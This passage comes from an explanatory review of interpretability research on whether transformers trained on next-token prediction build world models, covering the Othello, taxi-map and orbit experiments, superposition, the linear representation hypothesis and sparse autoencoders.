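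The Mess3 result may have a less interesting explanation. In that process, inputs with similar next-token probabilities also have similar belief states, so the network could produce the fractal just by encoding its next prediction. Shai and colleagues tested this with a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's encodings matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token predictions only weakly (0.31). The full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers.

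This is good evidence that the activations carry more information about latent states than predicting the next token requires. It is weaker evidence that the network uses this information, which is Harding's second condition, because Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs using these encodings. Such a linear encoding is also not strictly necessary, since they cite a hand-built transformer that solves the task with the three bits perfectly without one.

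### From toy processes towards natural text

The original experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A full belief state for natural language would need far more numbers than the residual stream has, so a model could keep it only in compressed form.

A model could track far fewer numbers by keeping a separate belief about each variable. Ten variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but ten separate beliefs need only 20 numbers, though they ignore connections between the variables. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes a 2026 follow-up by Shai and colleagues in which several hidden processes generated the tokens together. The transformers learned one belief state for each process and represented these states in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. Another follow-up, *Constrained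 belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), shows that attention changes how a transformer updates its beliefs, so real transformers depart somewhat from the ideal pattern.

Jerpelea brought the experiment closer to ordinary language by hiding a variable in text generated by Gemma-2-2B, a base model. While Gemma generated the text, Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated directions to its residual stream, which slightly changed its choice of words. The directions were arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbors, so each lasted about 20 tokens. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from scratch to predict the resulting 400,000 short documents.

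A linear probe on this network identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma's probabilities. The network had learned to track the direction without being given it, even though each token provides only weak evidence of it.

It is less clear how much the first network had learned about the variable's behavior. Jerpelea trained a second network on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. A probe on this network still reached about 52% on the original documents, so most of the success must come from recognizing the style of the last few tokens. The first network's small advantage disappeared before the first switch in each document, where knowing the order of the ring cannot help. This is consistent with the first network having also learned which direction tends to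 follow which. However, the hidden variable affected every token, so the experiment provides little evidence about distinctions that matter for only one token in 10,000.

### Shortcuts

A model can also find the correct state without updating it token by token. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. A simple example is a light switch that each input either flips or leaves alone. Tracking whether the light is on after every input takes 100 steps for 100 inputs, but one attention layer can count all the flips at once, and a feed-forward layer can then check whether the count is odd.

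Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any such automaton with far fewer layers than there are inputs. They then trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right for every automaton. The training data included the correct states, which a language model's training data does not. In a harder version, the models received only partial information about the state and still reached at least 99.6% accuracy on all five automata tested.

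The solution for the light switch was fragile. Accuracy dropped when sequences were longer than in training or when flips were more or less common. The errors were concentrated at counts that had been rare in training, as one would expect of a model that counts the flips and then looks up whether the count is odd. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a single state after each input, made no such errors.

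The transformer did encode whether the light was on, at least for familiar inputs, and a probe could probably have found this. But it had not learned the simple rule by which each flip changes the state. Both solutions have nearly the same loss on sequences like those in training, so we can't tell from a low loss which one a model uses. The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weak sense. A model that predicts well has distinguished the states that occurred in its inputs, but it may have no general way of working out the next state from the last. Liu and colleagues steered transformers towards the step-by-step solution by having them write out intermediate states and attend mainly to recent tokens, and these models worked on longer sequences.

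### Training that looks beyond the next token

In the repeating process, a transformer's last layer needs to produce only a probability of one half after either "01" or "10", so its final vector could be the same in both cases. Hu and colleagues prove that a model can predict every next token perfectly without its final vector being a belief state. This is consistent with the experiments of Shai and colleagues, who found beliefs spread over several layers. The model can also use attention to look up earlier text. According to Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, this ability removes the pressure to compress the past into one summary.

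One remedy is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens from the same position. This would force the final vector to distinguish "01" from "10", but Hu and colleagues prove that it does not guarantee a belief state either. Suppose one text continues with 00 or 11, and another with 01 or 10, each with equal probability. In both texts, each future token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that predicts each token separately need not distinguish the two texts.

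Multi-token prediction still seems to move models toward a consistent world model. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical analysis to show that it makes the internal states for different pasts more similar when those pasts lead to the same future token. They also trained small transformers to find routes through random networks of 100 nodes. For pairs of routes that differed in the next step but agreed on the one after, the average similarity of the internal states was 0.05 with next-token prediction and 0.23 with two-token prediction, on a scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction.

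The same effect can create false connections. Zhong and colleagues trained a minimal linear model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurred in the data.

Teoh and colleagues add a different task, next-latent prediction. A small extra network, used only in training, receives the transformer's final vector and the token that came next, and is trained to predict the transformer's next final vector. If both this and next-token prediction are perfect, the vector must be a belief state. From it, one can calculate the probabilities of the next token, then the vector that would follow each possible token, and so on to the end of the text. In a test on taxi routes, models trained with and without the extra task both made only legal next moves on familiar routes,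 but the model trained with it was somewhat more consistent in how it treated different routes to the same place.

The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues has a similar guarantee. It reads the beginning of a text forwards and the end backwards, and learns to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. It solved all the star-graph puzzles, including ones with five paths, on which ordinary training had done no better than picking a path at random.

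Some large models already learn to predict more than the next token. Dubois (2026) notes in *From Tokens to States* that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used multi-token prediction. Any structure researchers find in such a model, even before post-training, may come partly from that extra task.

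## Tests on board games, street maps and orbits

For a board game or a street map, a short program can calculate the true state after every token, so experimenters can check a network against it. They couldn't do the same for a newspaper article, because nobody could list all the latent states behind it. The best-known of these experiments used the board game Othello.

### Othello from lists of moves

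In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs then change color. Four discs start on the board, so a game can be written as a list of at most 60 moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello, with each move treated as a token. One version learned from about 110,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither received the rules or any sign that the tokens stood for squares on a grid. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.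 Memorizing games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

The legal moves depend on the color of the disc on each square. A probe with one hidden layer, trained to classify each square as black, white or empty, misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Linear probes always misclassified at least 20%, so the encoding seemed to be nonlinear.

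Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description, in which the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Because the network predicts moves for both players in turn, a black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, so no single direction in the activations can represent "black" throughout a game. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes for black, white and empty.

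Both teams also tested whether the network uses this encoding. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe reported a different state for one square, and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. They counted missed legal moves and illegal predictions as errors. The edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12, and they worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a vector at each layer:

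x′ = x + αd

Here x is the residual stream, d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the change. Changing a disc's color this way reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Othello-GPT thus meets all three of Harding's conditions for representation. Its activations carry information about the board, later layers use that information, and when the activations misrepresent the board, the model makes correspondingly wrong moves.

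The network's internal representation of the board explains only part of how it predicts moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often identifies all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it does the whole board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the internal board still changes the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses several methods at once.

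The result extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned similar features.

### Two routes to the same intersection

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the state of the game. In a version of Connect Four where each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and play continues until every column is full, a program could pick columns at random, without using any information about the board, and its move would be legal in more than 99% of positions.

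This example comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, who published stricter tests in 2024. They based them on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which concerns automata with finitely many states. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, though it may take many tokens to show the difference. This gives two tests:

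- Compression: take two histories that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one, and check that it accepts all of them after the other.
- Distinction: take two histories that lead to different states, and check whether the model separates them by the right continuations.

A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each text named a start and a destination and then listed directions such as N or SW. They trained separate transformers on the shortest routes, on the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and on random walks. The networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every top prediction was a legal turn, linear probes identified the current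 intersection at least 91% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. The new tests gave less favorable results. Vafa and colleagues also replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones and counted how many routes or games remained valid to the end.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 10% detours |
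|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Both Othello networks came from Li and colleagues. The one trained on random games, which had the clearest encoding of the board, also passes the stricter tests. Random data includes many legal moves that a purposeful player or driver would never make. Quantity may also matter, since there were well over a hundred times more random Othello games than championship ones. But the network trained on taxi routes with traffic did no better than the one trained on plain shortest routes, despite having 14 times as many tokens.

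Some of these tests are stricter than they look. A perfect predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would score badly on distinction. It should still pass the compression test, because the best way onward does not depend on how the taxi arrived. The compression test is also strict, since a single disagreement in 30 samples counts as a failure. Lowering the acceptance threshold to one in a million raised the random-walk network's compression score to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

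Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the distortions in the network's map.

A later experiment, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), suggests where the network goes wrong. It used pairs of fixed routes that meet at an intersection, and moved the destination farther and farther away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still placed both routes at the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. Apparently the network represents the two routes as having met, but fails to keep track of position on the long way to the destination. Training on more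 than next-token prediction helps somewhat. Teoh and colleagues reached a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi data with next-latent prediction, and Zhong and colleagues found that multi-token prediction also raised the score.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

Researchers can also test what a network has learned by giving it a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each text listed the positions of the planets at regular intervals, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. The network predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

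The simulated planets obey Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output this force. If it already kept track of masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough. But when they gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the test on about 10,000 simulated systems and looked for the law behind the network's predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple predictor was given the true masses, positions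 and velocities, symbolic regression on its predictions found the correct law all five times.

The network evidently did not apply Newton's law to the new task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first attributed this to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 values starts with its own random embedding, so the network has to learn from data that neighboring numbers are close together in space. In the trained network, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the embeddings only roughly (R² = 0.86), too imprecisely to calculate distances. However, the network's accurate predictions suggest that it has better information in some other form.

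They then trained new transformers on simplified orbits, using plain coordinates instead of tokens and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What these networks encoded depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law because, over a short interval, they give both location and speed, but an ellipse is easier to fit with many points.

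The networks with the longer context predicted more accurately, even though the variables that probes found in them describe the ellipse of the orbit rather than the force that causes it. An ellipse works very well for predicting the next position, and Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. Because Liu and colleagues relied on probes, they did not establish that the networks use either set of variables.

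### Squares that do not affect the next move

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello. They gave every board a random yes-or-no label, fine-tuned the networks on 100 labeled examples, and examined their answers for other boards. The networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, its board often had some discs wrong but allowed exactly the right set of legal moves.

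The networks may still have learned more than which moves were legal. In another test, transformers had to tell which color had more discs on the board, which can't be worked out from the legal moves. A transformer trained on Othello beforehand reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters.

Rofin and colleagues explain why a network would encode the whole board but some of it less well. Suppose that h is the activation vector at one position in one layer. Training can shape h in three ways: directly, through the error on the very next token; through pre-caching for later tokens; and through circuit sharing between positions. The gradient is exactly the sum of the three parts:

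∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

To separate these parts, they blocked the gradient at h. The direct part is what this removes from the gradient of the next-token loss, the pre-cached part is what it removes from the gradients of later losses, and the shared part is the rest. They trained a six-layer Othello transformer twice, with the same random seed and the same games in the same order. They took the final encoding of each square from the first run, then measured during the second how far each part of the gradient moved the network toward that encoding.

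A disc counts as useful at a given moment if changing its color would change which moves are legal. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each source's total influence on the encoding.

| Source of the signal | Useful discs | Other discs |
|---|---|---|
| Next move (direct) | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Later moves (pre-cached) | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared parameters | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
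| All three | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

Training to predict the next move gives the network no clear signal to encode a disc that doesn't affect that move. But the disc may matter several moves later, and the same parameters have to encode it at other points in the game where it does affect the next move. The network therefore still encodes such discs, but probes read them less accurately than discs that affect the next move, and the gap grows in deeper layers. This fits both the success of the early Othello probes and the confusion between boards with the same legal moves. The measurements come from one small network and cover only the 16 central squares. Rofin and colleagues did not apply the method to taxi routes or orbits.

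The researchers also tested simple language by training tiny transformers on children's stories written by GPT-4, with pre-caching blocked in some of them. Blocking it raised the average loss substantially, from 2.53 to 3.29. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of network, so the networks could learn simple syntax from predicting the next token alone. Pre-caching helped more with encoding how far into the story a passage came.

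Retraining a large model this way would be too expensive. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the researchers instead removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were especially common at both extremes, where the effect fell mostly on the next token or mostly on later ones. Strengthening features that mainly affect later tokens made the model write more code and punctuation.

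### Does a better encoding help later training?

If next-token prediction leaves parts of the state poorly encoded, developers could train a network on the state directly. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small Rubik's Cube with four squares per face. This cube has about 3.7 million states, none more than 11 moves from the solution. The transformers received the colors of a scrambled cube and learned to predict the shortest list of moves that solves it. The training text did not include the cube's states between those moves.

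Some networks learned only to predict moves. Others also learned to predict the colors of all 24 squares after each of a series of random moves, either beforehand or at the same time. Linear probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from the networks that had learned to predict colors. Those networks also relied more on the encoded state. When the experimenters replaced it with the state of another cube equally far from the solution, those networks were more likely than the others to choose a good move for the new cube.

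Gupta and colleagues then continued training the networks with reinforcement learning, rewarding only complete solutions. Every kind of network improved, but those with better encodings improved more, especially on cubes that needed many moves. Learning the state first worked better than learning both tasks together.

This is some evidence that a good encoding of the state makes later training more effective, though the study covers only one small architecture and one puzzle. The networks that learned the state first also trained on extra sequences of moves, so the encoding may not account for the whole gain. The method is hard to apply to language models because ordinary text rarely comes with labels for its latent states.

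### From toy worlds to ordinary text

The Othello experiments show that next-token prediction can be enough for a network to build and use an encoding of something it never observes, so claims that such training can only capture surface patterns are wrong. The experiments don't establish how often this happens in language models, whose situation differs from Othello-GPT's in ways that could make it more or less common.

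Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games of Othello and had nothing else to learn. A language model has to divide its parameters among a huge number of subjects, many of which appear only a few times in its training data. People also write with a purpose, so text is more like championship games or efficient taxi routes than random play. The networks trained on such purposeful data had the least coherent models of their worlds. On the other hand, text often states what toy data leaves implicit. Othello-GPT was never given the rules of Othello, but a language model's training data probably includes them many times, along with descriptions of Manhattan and Newton's law.

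A few of the tests used language models. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues posed puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one possible answer, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same arrangements open. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and a few values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the missing values were poor. All these models had been through post-training and are now well behind the best, so the results are weak evidence about what text prediction alone can produce or about current models.

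Tests like these also require a complete description of the true states, or at least a proposed one. The orbit experiments show that the result depends heavily on the proposal, since a network can fail a test for Newton's forces while encoding Kepler's ellipses. No one can propose a complete list of states for most of what people write about, such as a friendship or a political dispute. Experimenters can still study one variable at a time in ordinary text if they can check the right answer, such as a city's location or whether a verb's subject is singular or plural.

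## How concepts are laid out in a model's activations

At each position in a text, a language model may need to encode whether the subject is singular or plural, the language of the passage, the city under discussion and many other things, all in one vector of a few thousand numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons, the numbers inside a feed-forward layer, rarely follow the simplest arrangement in large language models, where each would correspond to one clear concept, and that many respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata takes a more favorable view of single neurons, but most research now looks for concepts in patterns across many of them.

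### One neuron per concept, or a pattern across many

The distinction between local and distributed representations is much older than language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a representation local if the network has one unit for each thing, and distributed if each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

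One of the main arguments for distributed representations is that they generalize automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern of activity for gorillas is similar, the same change in the connections also makes it predict that gorillas like onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the corrections mostly weaken the link between liking onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, while the link to the part specific to chimpanzees remains. With one unit per animal, learning about chimpanzees would not change the network's predictions about gorillas. The drawback of distributed representations is interference, where learning about one thing causes errors about unrelated things.

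"Distributed" covers two quite different strategies, which Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls composition and superposition. Olah borrows an example from neuroscience in which neurons that are either on or off encode colored shapes. With four colors and four shapes there are 16 combinations, and a network could encode them in several ways:

- **A local code** has 16 neurons, one per combination. It can show a red circle and a blue square at the same time.
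- **Composition** needs eight neurons, one for each color and each shape. But a red circle together with a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a blue circle with a red square.
- **Superposition**, in its most extreme form, needs only four neurons, because four on-off values have 16 patterns. No neuron means anything alone, and a later neuron generally can't pick out "red" by taking a weighted sum.

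Composition and superposition trade off against each other because both use the same activation space. If any combination of features may occur, m neurons can represent only m features, but if features never occur together, the number can grow exponentially with m. Language falls between these two cases because it involves an enormous number of concepts, but any one passage involves few of them.

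The local code also shows how a probe can mislead. A linear probe would find "red" in it by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, although the network has no feature for red.

### Adding a concept and reading it off

Word embeddings gave an early hint that networks combine features by adding directions. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Such arithmetic is less reliable than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

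The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to all of a network's layers: networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split this into two claims. Let zᵢ be the value of feature i for a given text, such as 1 if the text is about cats and 0 if not. Linear representation means that the activation vector h is a sum of directions aᵢ, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

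h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ that recovers its value to within a small error ε:

|bᵢ · h − zᵢ| < ε

The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ need not be the same. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat then has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Using the "cat" direction as a probe gives 1.6, which is too high because the probe also picks up happiness. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the "happy" direction, so it gives 1 for the happy cat and 0 for a happy text without a cat. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the direction that adds a concept is almost perpendicular to the one that detects it.

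Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. In a standard attention head, for example, one can multiply one coordinate of every query by ten and divide the same coordinate of every key by ten without changing any attention score. To work as before, a vector added to the queries must then be ten times larger along that coordinate, and a probe that reads the queries must be ten times smaller there. The rescaling can also change the angle between two concepts, so whether they are nearly perpendicular at that point in the network is not a fact about what the model computes.

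Yao and colleagues give an example from an experiment on why models refuse requests. The experimenters calculated one vector and added it to the activations, an edit whose effect depends on the vector's length. They also removed the activations' component along the vector, which depends only on its direction. Both edits worked, and the experimenters took both as evidence for a single "refusal direction", though the two results support somewhat different claims.

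Only experiments can show how much of a network is linear in any of these senses. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Their survey lists directions for sentiment, for the latitude and longitude of places, and for relations such as country and capital. Experimenters found no linear encoding for relations whose two halves seldom occur together in text, such as a company and its chief executive. The weak version is hard to refute, because success with one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it, as it did with Othello discs, which turned out to be encoded as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

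### Packing in more features than dimensions

Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions. Superposition means using more directions than that and tolerating some overlap. To see when networks do this, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny ones to squeeze a list of five features, x, through two numbers and then restore it:

h = Wx, y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each of the five columns of W gives the direction of one feature in a plane. When features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

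Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31. The rest are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighboring direction and −0.81 along the other two. Setting negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81s, and a small negative b removes the 0.31s. But if two features 144° apart are active together, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the inactive feature between them is 0.62. The network gets such inputs wrong. This does little harm overall because, if each of five independent features is absent 90% of the time, two or more are active in only 8% of inputs.

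Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which results carry over from these networks to real ones. Large models certainly have more room for nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√d, which for a vector of 4,096 numbers is 1/64, or about 0.016. If 25 other features are active, each with a strength of 1, their interference on a given readout partly cancels and typically comes to √25/64, or about 0.08. This is easy to distinguish from the value of 1 that a present feature would produce. With 1,600 active features, the interference would be about 0.63, and readouts would be unreliable.

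Garg and colleagues calculate how many directions fit. A set of m random directions has a chance of keeping every cosine below μ in size as long as

m² · exp(−dμ²/2) < 1

For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the layer's width squares that number, to roughly 780 million.

Suppose a layer stores m features, at most k of which are active at once, and a linear probe must read each one to within a fixed error ε. The main theorem shows that on the order of k² · log m neurons are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proof that this many neurons are enough is short. If the cosines between different features' directions are all below ε/k, then k active features with strengths of at most 1 can add an error of at most k ·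 ε/k = ε to any readout.

More elaborate decoding can recover the features from only about k · log(m/k) neurons. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed for elaborate decoding but roughly quadruples the neurons needed for linear readouts. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a simple nonlinear function to each linear readout doesn't help much. This matters because a neuron in the next layer computes little more than such a readout.

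The theorem covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up in the same direction. For a million features, with 25 active and an error below 0.5, the proof's construction would need about 138,000 neurons, far more than the width of most models. Typical interference is much smaller, as the figure of 0.08 shows, so real models can probably store many more features than the theorem guarantees, with occasional mistakes.

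A network may still leave some features out. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied a larger version of the toy model, with 10,000 features and an average of 50 active at once. Narrow networks gave some features a direction and ignored the others completely, even though all were equally common and important. Above a certain width, every feature got a direction. That width grows roughly as E · log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. When features differ in frequency, the more common ones are more likely to get a direction. If language models behave the same way, they should omit rare concepts first.

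### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, looking at neurons one at a time won't find them. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the directions from examples:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and save the activation vector h at one layer for every token.
2. Turn each h into a much longer list of numbers, f = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ). Each number says how active one entry of a learned dictionary is.
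3. Rebuild the vector from the dictionary, ĥ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one entry.
4. Adjust the matrices by gradient descent to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few entries at a time.
5. Read the passages in which an entry is most active, guess what it stands for, and test the guess by changing its value while the model runs.

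Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. Lee and colleagues describe entries for concepts ranging from words beginning with "w", in a model with 70 million parameters, to deception and security flaws in computer code, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Another entry in Claude 3 Sonnet was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its value made the model mention the bridge in its answers.

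However, the dictionaries leave part of the activations unexplained. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance at one middle layer. Nobody knows whether the rest is noise, rare features or something that isn't a sum of directions.

The entries also depend on the researcher's choices. A concept that has one entry in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and no dictionary size is obviously the one that gives the model's own features. Yao and colleagues point out that reconstruction alone isn't enough to identify the right features, because the entries can be mixed together and the directions adjusted to rebuild exactly the same vector. The penalty for using many entries rules out most such mixtures, but it also partly determines what the autoencoder finds.

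Sparse autoencoders had their most discouraging results in practical tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Sparse autoencoders still have an advantage when researchers don't know what to look for.

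### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit on a single line. Days of the week repeat, so Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic because if day k is at an angle of k · 360°/7, adding three days means turning by about 154°, whichever day one starts from. Mistral 7B also uses this two-dimensional structure in its calculations, for which a single direction would not be enough.

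Circles refute the strong version of the hypothesis if "direction" means a line. As Yao and colleagues note, circles are compatible with a version in which a feature can occupy a plane, since a plane, like a line, is a linear subspace. Activations could then be a sum of points in many planes and lines, and much of the geometry of superposition would still apply. The circular arrangement of weekdays has to do with patterns in how people use the words.

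Counting produces more complicated shapes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as a passage from an old email. The model has to break the line when the next word would not fit, and since it receives only tokens, it must work out how many characters each token adds.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model encodes the number of characters so far in a line as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder splits this curve into features, each active for a limited range of counts. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how far the line is from its limit. The model arranges these estimates so that a linear boundary separates cases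 where the next word fits from cases where it doesn't.

Interventions confirmed this account, and Gurnee and colleagues also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count. Each feature on the curve has a clear meaning, but even an accurate list of the features doesn't show that they form a curve, or that the model calculates by twisting it.

### The concepts a model can put into words

Probes and autoencoders treat all of activation space alike. In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that a small part of it has a special role, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experimenters looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word at some point, though not necessarily next. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at position t affects the final layer at that position and every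 later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

The averaging in J(ℓ) removes effects that depend on one particular context. Multiplying J(ℓ) by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Typically only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built from a few such directions.

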